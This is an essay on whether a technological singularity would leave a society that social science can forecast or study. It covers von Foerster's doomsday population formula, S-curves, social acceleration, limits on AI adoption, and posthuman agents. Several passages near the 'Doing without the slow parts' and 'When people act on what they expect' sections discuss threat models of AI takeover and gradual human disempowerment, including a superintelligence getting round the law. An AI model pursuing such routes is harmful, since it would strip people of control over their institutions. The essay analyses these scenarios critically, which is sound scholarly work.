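The solution is N = K/(T − t)^k, which is the hyperbola of the last section when k is 1. They fitted T, K and k to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The 0.87 puts the date in mid-November, give or take five and a half years. They also drew the contrast in the table above, noting that the time their population took to grow by a given factor shrank in proportion to the time left, whereas under exponential growth it would have stayed fixed.

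The formula gives a population of 6.9 billion for 2000, when the real population was a little over 6 billion, and 26.6 billion for 2020, when it was just under 8 billion. When the predicted doomsday came, researchers marked it with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026).

The authors had been confident about the date. They calculated that Charlemagne, given their equation and the evidence of his time, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Measured in years, they had to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond their last observation. But on their curve, population doubled fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and would have to double infinitely many times in that last 4 percent. Measured in doublings, the period they extrapolated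 was far longer than the period they had observed.

The data also left the date less certain than the margin suggests. In *End of the world in 2026?*, an online post with an interactive version of the model, readers can move T to about 2100 and k to 1.17 and still get a reasonably good fit. In 1960, that change would have more than doubled the time left until T.

The forecast did well for three decades, though. According to an abstract from the Canadian Mathematical Society (2010), the population was ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern says the shortfall began around 1993, according to Nigerian Tribune's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026). The difference of about a year hardly matters for a curve of this kind.

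Yet the trend had broken much earlier. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) reports that world population growth peaked at about 2.3 percent a year in 1963. The formula predicted only about 1.5 percent for that year, so the real population gained on the forecast. By 1993 the formula predicted 2.9 percent, but real growth had been slowing for thirty years. Anyone who checked only the total population would have missed the slowdown and thought the forecast was on course.

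Growth slowed because people had fewer children. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* lists easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the move to cities as causes. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, puts most weight on rising living standards, which gave people things they would rather do than raise large families. Contraception is partly technological, but a pill lowers the birth rate only if people want smaller families and can get it. These are social changes, and they ended a trend that, on the authors' account, had continued through several technological revolutions.

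"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady, and estimated that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The birth rate is now slightly less than half that level, although no such mechanism exists.

In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern draws on von Foerster's archive and describes him as a trained magician who never revealed the trick. MacEachern also notes that von Foerster's "Doomsday" paper leaves open whether the "peoplo-stat", its proposed mechanism for controlling population, would have meant birth control or coercion.

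Von Foerster's paper forecast what would happen if population growth continued, and it stated that condition in its subtitle. Many people took the forecast as unconditional. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race". The condition needed social analysis, because whether growth would continue depended on what families wanted. A forecaster would have learned from such analysis what to watch, but might still not have been able to date the change. The demographer Peter McDonald, cited by IBTimes UK, considers fertility hard to predict more than about ten years ahead.

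A Singularitarian can fairly object that machines wouldn't choose to have smaller families, as people did. If software minds could copy themselves, the feedback that failed among humans might work among them. The history of human population growth doesn't rule this out. Thorstad concludes from it only that past acceleration does not by itself show that acceleration will last. Anyone who predicts that it will last also has to explain what would sustain it.

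### Choosing a curve, and guessing where it bends

Alexander Chislenko, who also commented on Vinge in 1998, suspected that people choose badly which curves to plot. They first watched the population explosion, and when that slowed, they moved on to energy consumption, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. He thought it natural to focus on whatever is about to peak, because it is the hottest trend of the moment, and then to see all of history as preparation for it. He recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

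Chislenko's warning is about how we select evidence, so we can't use it to conclude that any particular curve is about to flatten. Computers kept improving for many years after he wrote. His more useful point was that a projection without an analysis of mechanisms is "just a mental exercise".

Modis, a physicist who works as a forecaster, offers a mechanism. He argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, because its rate depends both on how much growth has happened and on how much remains. The simplest version is the logistic function, where M is the ceiling, t0 the midpoint and α the steepness:

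X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t0)))

Early on, growth toward a ceiling is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth. Modis calculates that the two differ by 15 percent, enough for most people to see, when growth has reached about 13 percent of its ceiling. A quantity at that point can still grow roughly sevenfold. He uses this to argue against Kurzweil, who writes of a "knee" at which exponential growth begins to transform society. Modis estimates from oil production, computer chips and population that such knees come at 7 to 13 percent of the ceiling, so at most a fourteenfold increase would follow.

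If Modis is right, the forecast horizon eventually gets longer. While growth still looks exponential, an analysis that holds until technology has improved eightfold still lasts 12 months. But once technology passes an eighth (12.5 percent) of its ceiling, it can no longer improve eightfold, so technical progress alone will never make a new analysis obsolete. This happens at about the time the bend in the growth curve becomes visible.

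Kurzweil has replied that individual S-curves flatten, but new ones replace them as one kind of technology takes over from another. He accepts that the overall trend will level off, but only after the singularity, when he thinks it will no longer matter. Modis answers that the small curves together form a larger S-curve, which flattens too.

Both can be right, because the dispute is about where the large curve bends, which is hard to tell from early data. Modis's curve for world population flattens when he fits it to data from 1900 to 2009, but when he starts from the time of Christ, it reaches a ceiling of about 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent. He also judged that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population, and expected it to stop at 33 percent outside America and the European Union within about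 a decade. Internet use has since gone well past both figures. He had allowed for a later wave of growth in poorer countries, but not for one in America.

Thorstad gives a reason growth might slow that doesn't depend on fitting a curve. Good ideas get harder to find because people find the easy ones first. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold over that period, and companies kept up the pace by using vastly more money and labour. On that evidence, even steady exponential growth took increasing effort. Hyperbolic growth would need each improvement to make the next one come sooner, through many doublings.

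### Acceleration as something to study

Historians and sociologists wrote about a shrinking view ahead long before most of them had heard of a technological singularity. In essays from the 1970s, the German historian Reinhart Koselleck distinguished the "space of experience" (what people have learned from the past) from the "horizon of expectation" (what they hope for or fear). In a farming village where methods hardly changed, a woman could expect her grandchildren to live much as her grandparents had. Koselleck argued that experience and expectation began to diverge in Europe in the later eighteenth century, when people started to expect a future unlike anything they had experienced. Sociology developed over the next century, largely as an attempt to understand this change.

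The philosopher Hermann Lübbe described the same process as a "contraction of the present". By the present he meant the period in which past experience is still a reliable guide to action. The more innovations a society produces in a year, the shorter that period becomes. Its length is very close to the horizon h, with F standing for how much change can happen before past experience stops being reliable. Lübbe connected this contraction with the growth of museums, since a society that makes things obsolete quickly has more to preserve.

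In his book on social acceleration, published in German in 2005, the sociologist Hartmut Rosa distinguished three things that people often confuse. Technical acceleration means that transport, communication and production get faster. The acceleration of social change means that jobs, families and habits don't last as long. Rosa suggests that occupations once passed from parent to child, later lasted one working life, and now often change several times within it. The third is the acceleration of the pace of life, which means that people try to fit more into a day.

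Rosa found the link between faster technology and a faster pace of life puzzling, because machines that save time should leave people with more of it. He argues that the number of tasks grows faster than the speed at which people do them. If an email takes half as long to write as a letter but you write three times as many, you spend 50% more time on your correspondence. Under Rosa's scheme, anyone who infers faster social change from faster machines has to demonstrate the connection, which the speed argument often assumes.

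Judy Wajcman, a sociologist of technology, doubts that the connection is as general as Rosa's account suggests. In *Pressed for Time* (2015), she argues that devices alone do not set the pace of life. Domestic appliances, for instance, did not cut housework by as much as their makers promised, partly because people began to expect cleaner homes and clothes. She also argues that the feeling of being rushed is very unevenly spread. It is strongest in households where both parents have jobs, particularly among mothers.

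Researchers can investigate the disagreement between Rosa and Wajcman with employment records, time diaries and interviews. They couldn't do so if fast technical change made societies impossible to study. The disagreement also bears on the model at the start of this section, in which the useful life of an analysis depended only on technology. If Wajcman is right, a doubling in the power of machines may transform one household's week and barely change another's, depending on who does the housework and what employers expect.

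## Do people and institutions still set the pace when technology accelerates?

An invention changes a society only when people put it to use. Somebody has to pay for it and build it into a product, and managers have to rearrange work around it. Legislators or judges may have to decide whether to allow it, and people who stand to lose from it will often fight it. Every month, a laboratory could find a better way to diagnose cancer, but patients would get only the methods that hospitals had bought and doctors had learned to use.

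People who make the speed argument tend to overlook these steps. If the steps are necessary, even very rapid invention leaves a transition in which social scientists can study who pays, adapts and resists. But if the owners of powerful machines can skip them, the speed argument regains much of its strength.

### The resistive term

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction novelist, argued in his 1998 comment on Vinge that any singularity becomes non-singular once you add "a simple resistive term", and that there always is one. In theory, the current in a perfect electrical circuit driven at exactly the right frequency would grow without limit, but real wires have resistance, which keeps the current finite. Benford expected glitches, power failures and other people to limit runaway technology in the same way.

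Benford accepted that a small group might pass beyond our horizon. But its members would still need to eat, or at least keep their machines running, and to protect themselves from an outraged and envious majority. To command physical power they would have to deal with everybody else, and he thought the real change would happen in those dealings. Vinge replied that some barriers we consider immovable may be misconceptions. He also thought his superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on those who stayed behind.

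Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, had a similar objection but took his examples from business. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Even if a superintelligence appeared suddenly, he argued, it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and machines before it could change the world. It would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Most of its work would move at the pace of the slower organisations around it, though it would speed them up a little. The speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everybody else. One or two, he thought, would make little difference to the economy as a whole.

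More cited office computers as evidence. Companies had used them for decades, he wrote, but productivity gains had become apparent only in the last few years, as firms redesigned their procedures around the machines. The economist Paul Krugman notes that electrification also took a long time to deliver its full economic benefits, and that studying it helped economists understand the similar delay with information technology. But he thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight. The productivity boom that computers eventually brought ended disappointingly early, and the great boom after the Second World War did not come from radical new technologies. A forecaster can therefore infer little from the date of an invention about when, or whether, an economy will speed up.

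The speed of adoption can change. In his 1998 comment, Sandberg recalled that Swedes in the 1980s had called the mobile phone *yuppie-nalle*, the yuppie's teddy bear, because hardly anyone but the rich owned one. By 1998 a sizeable share of the population did. He had seen figures suggesting that each new technology spread faster than earlier ones. But he thought the speed of spread mattered relative to the speed at which new technologies appeared. If they appeared faster than they spread, the gaps between groups would widen. Vinge agreed that this could happen and imagined something like a third world scattered through every country, perhaps city block by city block, with acute social strains. A sociologist could begin studying which blocks would be affected, and how their residents would respond, before the machines arrived.

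### Does society take up only what it can absorb?

Hanson goes further in *Assimilated Futures*, arguing that society's ability to adapt is one of the main limits on how fast we adopt new technologies. People don't buy machines they can't work out how to use or don't want to use. He has therefore long thought it backwards to worry that technology will change faster than society can adapt.

Hanson supports this with a 2012 essay by Venkatesh Rao. In Rao's example, a jetliner passenger travels at 500 miles an hour in a plane capable of frightening acrobatics, but feels only what an ancestor could have felt on a fast chariot or a boat. Airlines and designers work hard to achieve this. Rao thinks products succeed when they leave people's experience nearly unchanged, however radical the technology underneath. Hanson therefore wants to foresee what he calls the assimilated future, the world as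 its inhabitants will see it once they are used to it.

Rao himself gives an exception. Widespread obesity suggests that abundant food arrived before people learned that most of them could not cope with it. Commenters on Hanson's post added others. One pointed out that generals can use an atomic bomb without waiting for the norms of warfare to change. Another asked what would stop one part of society from adapting faster than the rest, and observed that specialised groups have more say than he does in how technology affects his life.

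Despite these objections, Hanson's claim still stands for dishwashers and most office software, where the people who adopt a technology are also the ones who have to adapt to it. It fails where one group adopts a technology and another has to live with the consequences. An employer, for example, may install monitoring software long before the staff have adapted to being watched. How far adoption can get ahead of adaptation in such cases depends on who makes the decision and what the others can do to stop it.

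Treder (2010) wrote *Why Slow Matters* for enthusiasts of radical technology who yearned for new inventions to make current political arguments irrelevant. He told them that politics would not disappear. Much of his case rests on his belief that change would be slow, which Singularitarians dispute. But he also quotes the futurist Jamais Cascio, who describes politics as what happens when people have different goals and a persistent relationship. That description applies at any speed of technological change. It would stop applying only if one party no longer had to deal with the others. Faster change can even add to the disagreements, since a town that gets a new kind of machine every month has more to quarrel about than one that gets one every ten years.

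### From a method to a changed society

In a 2025 essay comparing AI with electricity, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the adoption objection into a general account of AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a conference talk on the essay, divides the path from invention to social change into four stages, each with its own measure and its own limits on speed.

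| Stage | Example | What to measure it with | Something that slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same approaches |
| Products and applications | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much a tool helps its users | A capable system may be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn |
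| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend new work, classes a new version of a language model as an invention and a legal research tool built on it as an innovation. Diffusion begins when many law firms take up the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion into two parts because a lawyer can learn to use the tool in a few weeks, but her firm may have to change how it bills clients and trains junior staff before it gains much.

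At the first stage, a model may pass the bar exam, but Narayanan points out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. A product must also be reliable, and its developers can often make it reliable only by watching people use it, so slow adoption slows invention too. This is partly why self-driving cars took decades. The last stage may be the slowest, since it often requires many people to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the problems this causes have become plain.

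They also distinguish deployment, when a company makes a capability available, from diffusion, when people use it enough to matter. A company can now deploy to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Narayanan presented early figures in which about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. He put the gain in labour productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of working hours. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included software that types up dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

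Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other evidence is weaker than they suggest. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months and then apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Growth did slow sharply, as they say, but few products double their users in a year once they have 100 million. They also report that nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Yet use rose dramatically once OpenAI added a switch that selected such a model automatically. The obstacle had mainly been users' unwillingness to hunt through a menu, rather than slowness to change their habits. OpenAI removed it with a single release, but a better menu will not remove the obstacles to change in air traffic control.

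The normal-technology view is an odd case against the claim that social forecasting is pointless, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not think the social effects of AI are predictable. They say its social impact three to five years ahead is anyone's guess, even if the technology stops improving. They note that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published forecasts in 2021 that were remarkably accurate about the technology but, as he has acknowledged, mostly wrong about the direction of social change. They also limit their own forecast, declining to say what follows the world of advanced AI they describe. They recommend resilience, the ability of institutions to respond quickly to effects nobody foresaw. To build it, a government needs to know which institutions are fragile and who depends on them, and most of this social analysis does not require a forecast.

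Henry Farrell, in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, thinks computer scientists have few specific arguments about what AI's social effects will be. He also gives a political reason for slow adoption: people may need to transform their economy and society to use a major technology, and they struggle over which changes should happen and who should benefit. Calling the delay a "bottleneck" can obscure this struggle. A rule that requires a doctor to approve every prescription delays the company that sells diagnostic software, but it also protects patients and the doctor's income. Whether the rule survives depends on how those groups organise, so you could not predict it by studying the software alone.

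### Thirty days at the regulator

Suppose a company's programmers spend 70 days writing and testing a new version of the software that hospitals use to calculate drug doses, and a regulator then spends 30 days checking it. If AI makes the programmers' work ten times faster, they finish in 7 days, but the regulator still takes 30. The release then takes 37 days instead of 100, so the whole process is only about 2.7 times as fast.

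In general, if a share p of a process becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

With p at 0.7 and s at 10, S is 1/0.37, or about 2.7. S cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however large s becomes. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

The regulator's share of the total time rises from 30 percent before the change to 81 percent after it. Making the programming ten times faster again would save about six days, while persuading the regulator to work twice as fast would save fifteen. As the machines get faster, more of the remaining delay depends on people. Forecasters of release dates should therefore spend less time studying programming and more time studying the regulator's staff, budget and fear of scandal.

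The formula also sets a minimum forecast horizon. Suppose a sociologist's study of how nurses use this software stays useful for a fixed number of new versions, which used to take three years. After the programming speeds up tenfold, the study stays useful for a little over 13 months. If programming took no time at all, it would still stay useful for almost 11 months, as long as the regulator took 30 days. The horizon could shrink much further under the growth curves of the speed argument, but it can't here because each new version has to wait for a person.

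Speeding up one step can achieve less than the formula suggests. A regulator who checks one product at a time can get through about twelve a year. If twelve companies already keep that regulator busy and all their programmers become faster, the queue gets longer but hospitals receive no more software. Hanson pointed out in 1998 that a one-off cut in calculation time gives the economy a one-off jump in output, but does not necessarily make it grow faster afterwards.

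This assumes that the regulator will still take 30 days. AI might speed up the regulator's work too, which would shorten the minimum time between releases. Or the company might find a way around the regulator, in which case it could release a new version every 7 days, fourteen times as fast as before. Most of the disagreement between Singularitarians and sociologists is about whether institutional delays like this one would last.

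### Doing without the slow parts

A Singularitarian can accept every example so far and reply that the institutions in them slow down only people who need their permission or business. A very capable AI, or whoever owns it, might replace slow institutions instead of persuading them to change.

AI laboratories seem to be where technology can most easily advance without waiting for other people and institutions to adopt it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes that we might soon build a system "smart enough to develop its own successor", which would start a process of self-improvement and utterly transform the economy. While that process consists of software research, it doesn't require hospitals to buy anything or lawyers to change their habits. The laboratory needs computers, electricity and money. Wide adoption helps to pay for these, but investors who expect large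 profits later may provide the money in advance. AI could therefore become much more capable while the results of surveys of working hours barely changed.

Production might follow the same path. The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed growth models in which AI lets capital "self-replicate", because machines can do the work of making more machines, and "self-improve", because machines can also do research. Self-replication typically speeds up growth and lowers workers' share of income, and self-improvement speeds up growth further. Trammell and Korinek conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both. In such an economy, firms have less need to wait for staff to learn new methods, because fewer of their methods depend on staff.

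Vinge wrote in 1998 that advanced regions had sometimes been reluctant to scrap infrastructure they had paid for, while regions that had none could adopt the latest kind without that loss. He expected an era of "throw-away" infrastructure, in which new systems would be so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them even after investing heavily in old ones. A new company with no staff to retrain could take customers from an old one that was still discussing how to adapt.

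Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on the power of AI lie outside the systems, and that no system can remove them by improving its own design. They said in 2025 that AI was nowhere near improving itself recursively, but that their case did not depend on this. In a footnote, however, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. They also say that many of the limits *should* lie outside the systems. As they acknowledge, this makes their thesis partly a recommendation, which people may not follow.

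*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that they exclude superintelligent AI from their account of how people and machines will divide the work, because they consider the idea incoherent as people usually conceive it. Someone who thinks the idea is coherent can therefore agree with them about every AI they discuss and still believe in a singularity.

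The Singularitarian reply works well for research on software and much less well for everything else. If a system designs a better battery, somebody still has to make it, and a factory needs land, materials and a connection to the electricity grid. People own these things, and laws govern many of them. A superintelligence could buy them or find ways round the law, or its owner could seize them, but each of these involves dealing with other people in the way Benford had in mind. When new firms destroy old ones, workers lose their jobs and towns lose tax revenue. Historians have long studied such episodes, and replacing an institution usually provokes more conflict than reforming it.

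The replacement would leave no transition worth studying only if somebody pulled far ahead of everyone else almost at once. In 1998 Sandberg set out the conditions for a "dominant technology", one that gave its first owner nearly unlimited power. No other technology could stop it, including simple ones like hiding and infiltration. The owner would need a large enough lead to prevent anyone from developing a rival, and the means to detect attempts. The owner would also have to be clearly willing to use it, even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally. Nuclear weapons did not meet these conditions, since the United States could not stop other countries from building their own. Sandberg thought superintelligence was unlikely to meet them either, because there would be plenty of earlier research and competing groups. He assumed that the leader's advantage would not grow too quickly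 for others to follow, which believers in an intelligence explosion deny.

The reply also implies that slow adoption can make a shock larger as well as delay it. If laboratories advance quickly while everyone else adopts slowly, the gap between what machines can do and what institutions have adjusted to will grow. When a government or a large company finally does adopt, it may take in ten years of progress at once. More was confident that the effects of even a sudden superintelligence would be continuous, but his argument shows only that they would take time.

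### When people act on what they expect

The discussion so far has covered people mainly as a source of delay. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that people may also change the direction of technology, and may do so before any singularity arrives.

He directs it against scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of their societies bit by bit instead of in a sudden takeover. In one, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. In another, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, AI replaces people in work, culture and government, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests because they no longer depend on people. Jedlička credits both with taking society seriously, but objects that their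 feedback loops run only one way. In both scenarios, each loss of control makes the next more likely, and hardly anybody notices and fights back.

He proposes several mechanisms that could push events off such a path. People act on their beliefs about a situation, so depositors who wrongly think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, whether the public blames AI for a round of redundancies may matter more than whether AI caused it. Such beliefs can lead to organised action. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike, partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička imagines opposing blocs of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and people it has displaced.

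Other mechanisms concern institutions. Early choices can be very hard to undo. Britain settled a long conflict over the width of railway tracks with the Gauge Act of 1846, and in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty. Jedlička expects early decisions about how to train AI, and whether to publish a model's weights, to have similarly lasting effects on later systems. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and welfare systems differ. A worldwide slide into disempowerment would have to happen in all three despite these differences.

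The last group of mechanisms is psychological. Jedlička cites a study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. Some people who grow up with such machines may defend them. Others may feel that the machines limit their freedom and rebel, a response psychologists call reactance. He thinks both reactions are plausible and could add to the political conflict between the two blocs.

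Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for what happens when responses to an expected technological singularity become strong enough to redirect the technology itself. Ordinary protest or a delay in regulation does not qualify. He thinks society may change before the technology breaks through, simply because people believe the breakthrough is coming, whereas most accounts put the breakthrough first. People might then prevent the breakthrough, which would make the prediction of a singularity self-defeating.

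Jedlička's criticism of the scenarios is partly fair, since it would be strange if billions of people lost their livelihoods and none of them organised. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, as he notes, and assume that AI would help the state's security forces contain it. His historical examples do not settle whether they are right. The writers' strike worked because studios needed writers. People whom machines have already replaced cannot hurt their employer by striking, and a state that no longer relies on soldiers need not worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. As Jedlička says, the machine-breakers also often had only a short-lived effect. Resistance therefore seems most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still depend on the people who resist. Neither the disempowerment scenarios nor his paper states this conditional forecast outright, and a labour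 historian could help to test it.

Expecting a singularity may also speed up the work that people fear. Farrell traces part of the AI industry's origins to the speculations of Vinge and Good. OpenAI's founders said they chose a non-profit structure because commercial incentives might lead developers to risk human extinction. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared it was becoming too greedy and careless. In both cases, people who took the danger seriously founded another laboratory to work on advanced AI. Studying only processor speeds would not have revealed why these companies exist.

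Jedlička does not claim to predict when a social singularity would come or how it would end. Revolutions and wars have often surprised even the people who took part in them, and a failed uprising may strengthen the order it was meant to overthrow. His paper makes forecasting harder, because forecasters have to allow for sudden breaks in public behaviour as well as in technology. He offers his mechanisms to widen the range of futures that people consider, and admits that he has not turned them into a procedure for building scenarios.

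If expectations can alter the pace of technology, the belief that nothing people do will matter can alter it too. In 2010, Treder worried that people who were waiting for technology to eliminate poverty and politics would do less about either in the meantime. Companies would still choose what to build and governments would still choose what to permit, but they would hear less from people who thought it was too late to weigh in.

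## Would there still be a society to study?

Hospitals, regulators and trade unions can slow a technology down only while they exist. According to the no-society argument, a singularity would eliminate them without creating new institutions for sociologists to study. Yudkowsky meant this when he predicted in 1998 that our society would "evaporate".

The strong form of the argument starts from the minds Vinge imagined, which can copy, merge and resize themselves. Social scientists assume that people are separate and that each stays the same person for decades. Suppose a mind borrows money and then makes a thousand copies of itself. Do all of them owe the money, or only one? If the lender merges with the borrower, is there still a debt? Marriage, voting, inheritance and punishment raise similar questions. On this view, these questions have no answers because the concepts only fit creatures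 like us. Without those concepts, the argument goes, social science has nothing to describe.

Vinge supplies the premises of the argument that no society would remain, but he doesn't draw its conclusion. He thought that even a mind that kept to itself would outgrow the idea of a person. If its capacity never changed, after a few thousand years it would be more like a repeating tape loop. To live forever it would have to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could then have with the soul it had once been. But he also placed the new era within a "larger tradition of change and cooperation" that may be older than life, and cooperation takes at least two parties. He mentioned a rule of Good's for such a world, that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you.

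A society can be too strange for us to recognise and still be possible to study. A merchant from 1400 who walked into a modern trading firm would see people staring at lit panels and might not guess that anyone was buying or selling, yet economists can analyse what happens there. Vinge gives good reasons to expect that we would not recognise a society of shifting selves. Whether we could analyse it is a separate question, and there is one large precedent to test it on.

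### A singularity in the past

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) thinks the singularity has already happened. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, he identifies it with the industrial revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and says it was over by the end of 1918. He calls this a "semi-crank pet notion", but he finds the usual signs of a singularity in that period. Technology grew exponentially and so unpredictably that even geniuses could not extrapolate it over the long term. People's surroundings, mentality and social organisation changed profoundly, the old limits of space and time disappeared, and people embraced a fusion with machines.

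His last two signs are that vast, inhuman systems for processing information and controlling behaviour came into being, and that they kept expanding. He means self-regulating markets and modern bureaucracies, which operate without regard for people, including the people who make them up. He settles for the word "drive" to describe their expansion because "purpose" would make them sound too human.

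Farrell takes up a similar idea in an essay for his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, written some weeks after Vinge's death. He compares two old answers to the question of whether people can understand what they have collectively made. The eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico thought people could understand history because they make it. In Kafka's novels, the hero struggles against mechanisms too large and complex for anyone to grasp. Farrell thinks arguments about the singularity are footnotes to the perplexity that the Industrial Revolution caused.

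Farrell finds both answers in current debates about AI. One camp expects superhuman machines to reason towards goals we could understand, and hopes to predict or restrain them with game theory. Another, inspired by the philosopher Nick Land, celebrates technology and capitalism as forces that will shatter our understanding. Farrell bets that both are wrong. He doesn't expect AI systems to have wills of their own any time soon, but he doesn't think they are chaos either. We will never fully understand them, just as we don't fully understand markets, bureaucracies or democracies, but we still live with those, moderate them, and set them against one another.

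Much of this partial understanding came from sociology. Auguste Comte introduced the word "sociology" in the late 1830s, when France had been through a revolution and was beginning to industrialise. Friedrich Engels, whose father part-owned a cotton mill near Manchester, published a study of the English working class in 1845. He described how shops along the main roads hid the slums from the businessmen who travelled past them every day. In 1887 Ferdinand Tönnies contrasted communities, which kinship and custom hold together, with societies of strangers who deal by contract.

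Émile Durkheim asked in 1893 what could hold people together once they no longer did the same work or believed the same things. He answered that specialised workers depend on one another. Four years later he compared suicide rates across countries, religions and periods, and argued that sudden prosperity, like sudden ruin, could raise them. Max Weber explained how a bureaucracy works through written rules, files and salaried officials whose jobs outlast them. These writers learned to analyse, among other things, the systems Shalizi calls "inhuman".

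Nobody in 1750 had the concepts that scholars later used to explain industrial society. Scholars invented them when the old ones failed, and Hanson expected people to do the same for posthuman minds. But this took a long time. Durkheim's book on the division of labour came out more than a century after the first water-powered cotton mills, too late to help a weaver who lost his living in 1820.

A more serious limitation of the precedent is that the people who went into the factories were still human. Each had one body, a childhood and a single death, so Durkheim could count suicides. Weber wanted sociologists to explain what people do by working out what it means to them, which is easier when the sociologist is the same kind of creature. Researchers can interview the people who work in markets and bureaucracies, even if those institutions are inhuman. One reader of Farrell's essay suggested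 that Vinge had been trying to describe a break in selfhood itself, like the one that some accounts place between modern people and those who lived before prisons and modern ideas of madness. Historians do study those earlier people, but they are studying other humans.

The political scientist Paul Musgrave suggests that some features of human society may be common to any complex collection of agents, while others may come from the limits of creatures with DNA that evolved on Earth (Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]*). He thinks social scientists should try to work out which are which.

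### What does social analysis need?

The study of society depends very little on its subjects having bodies. It requires several agents, meaning things that act on what they know and want. Something they want must be scarce, what each gets must depend partly on what the others do, and they must have some way to reach agreements or coerce one another. Economists and game theorists can start work under these conditions, whether the agents are shopkeepers or machines.

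Sociology usually requires more of the agents it studies than economics does. Sociologists study norms, status, loyalty and shared identity, so they need agents that form groups and care about belonging to them, in ways we can at least partly understand. Economics might therefore remain useful after sociology no longer is.

Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, are more optimistic. They think the interactions among agents shape a society much more than what the agents are like, so the specific characteristics of future agents "do not matter". A standard example from game theory suggests otherwise. Two agents each choose whether to share or grab. If both share, each gets 3. If both grab, each gets 1. If only one grabs, the grabber gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

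A selfish agent grabs no matter what the other does, because grabbing earns it 5 rather than 3 if the other shares, and 1 rather than 0 if the other grabs. So both grab and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. If each instead cared about the other's gains exactly as much as its own, as two copies of one mind might, each would try to maximize the total. Sharing produces a larger total whether the other shares (6 rather than 5) or grabs (5 rather than 2), so both would share. The rules and payoffs are the same in both societies, so the difference in behavior comes entirely from what the agents are like.

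Veitas and Weinbaum also expect abundance to remove the constraints that make agents compete for limited resources, which would threaten the second requirement, scarcity. But a mind that can copy itself can use up any abundance by making more copies. Whether it does so depends on what it wants and what the law allows, so the answer still depends on society.

How much of social science would still apply after a singularity depends on the kind of world that follows. That world could have many competing minds, minds that copy or merge until they no longer act separately, or a single decision-maker at the highest level (a singleton).

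### Many competing minds

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes the first case at book length. In a talk with the same title, Hanson explains the technology by comparing it to running an old program on a new computer. You can study how the program works and write a new version, or you can write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the program without understanding it.

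Emulating a brain would take cheap, fast parallel computers, a scan fine enough to show which cells connect to which, and a model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. The resulting brain emulation, or "em", would respond as the original person did and remember that person's life, so somebody would have to convince it that it was the copy. Hanson thinks this could become possible within about a century.

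Hanson's book is a very long conditional forecast. He asks what would happen to the world if ems were cheap, and sets aside the questions people usually ask about whether an em would be conscious or would really be you. He assumes this one technology, then applies the standard results of one academic field after another, moving on whenever the analysis gets hard. His main tool is supply and demand, so he assumes a lot of competition and little regulation. He also assumes that people can copy, erase, speed up or slow down an em but can hardly edit it.

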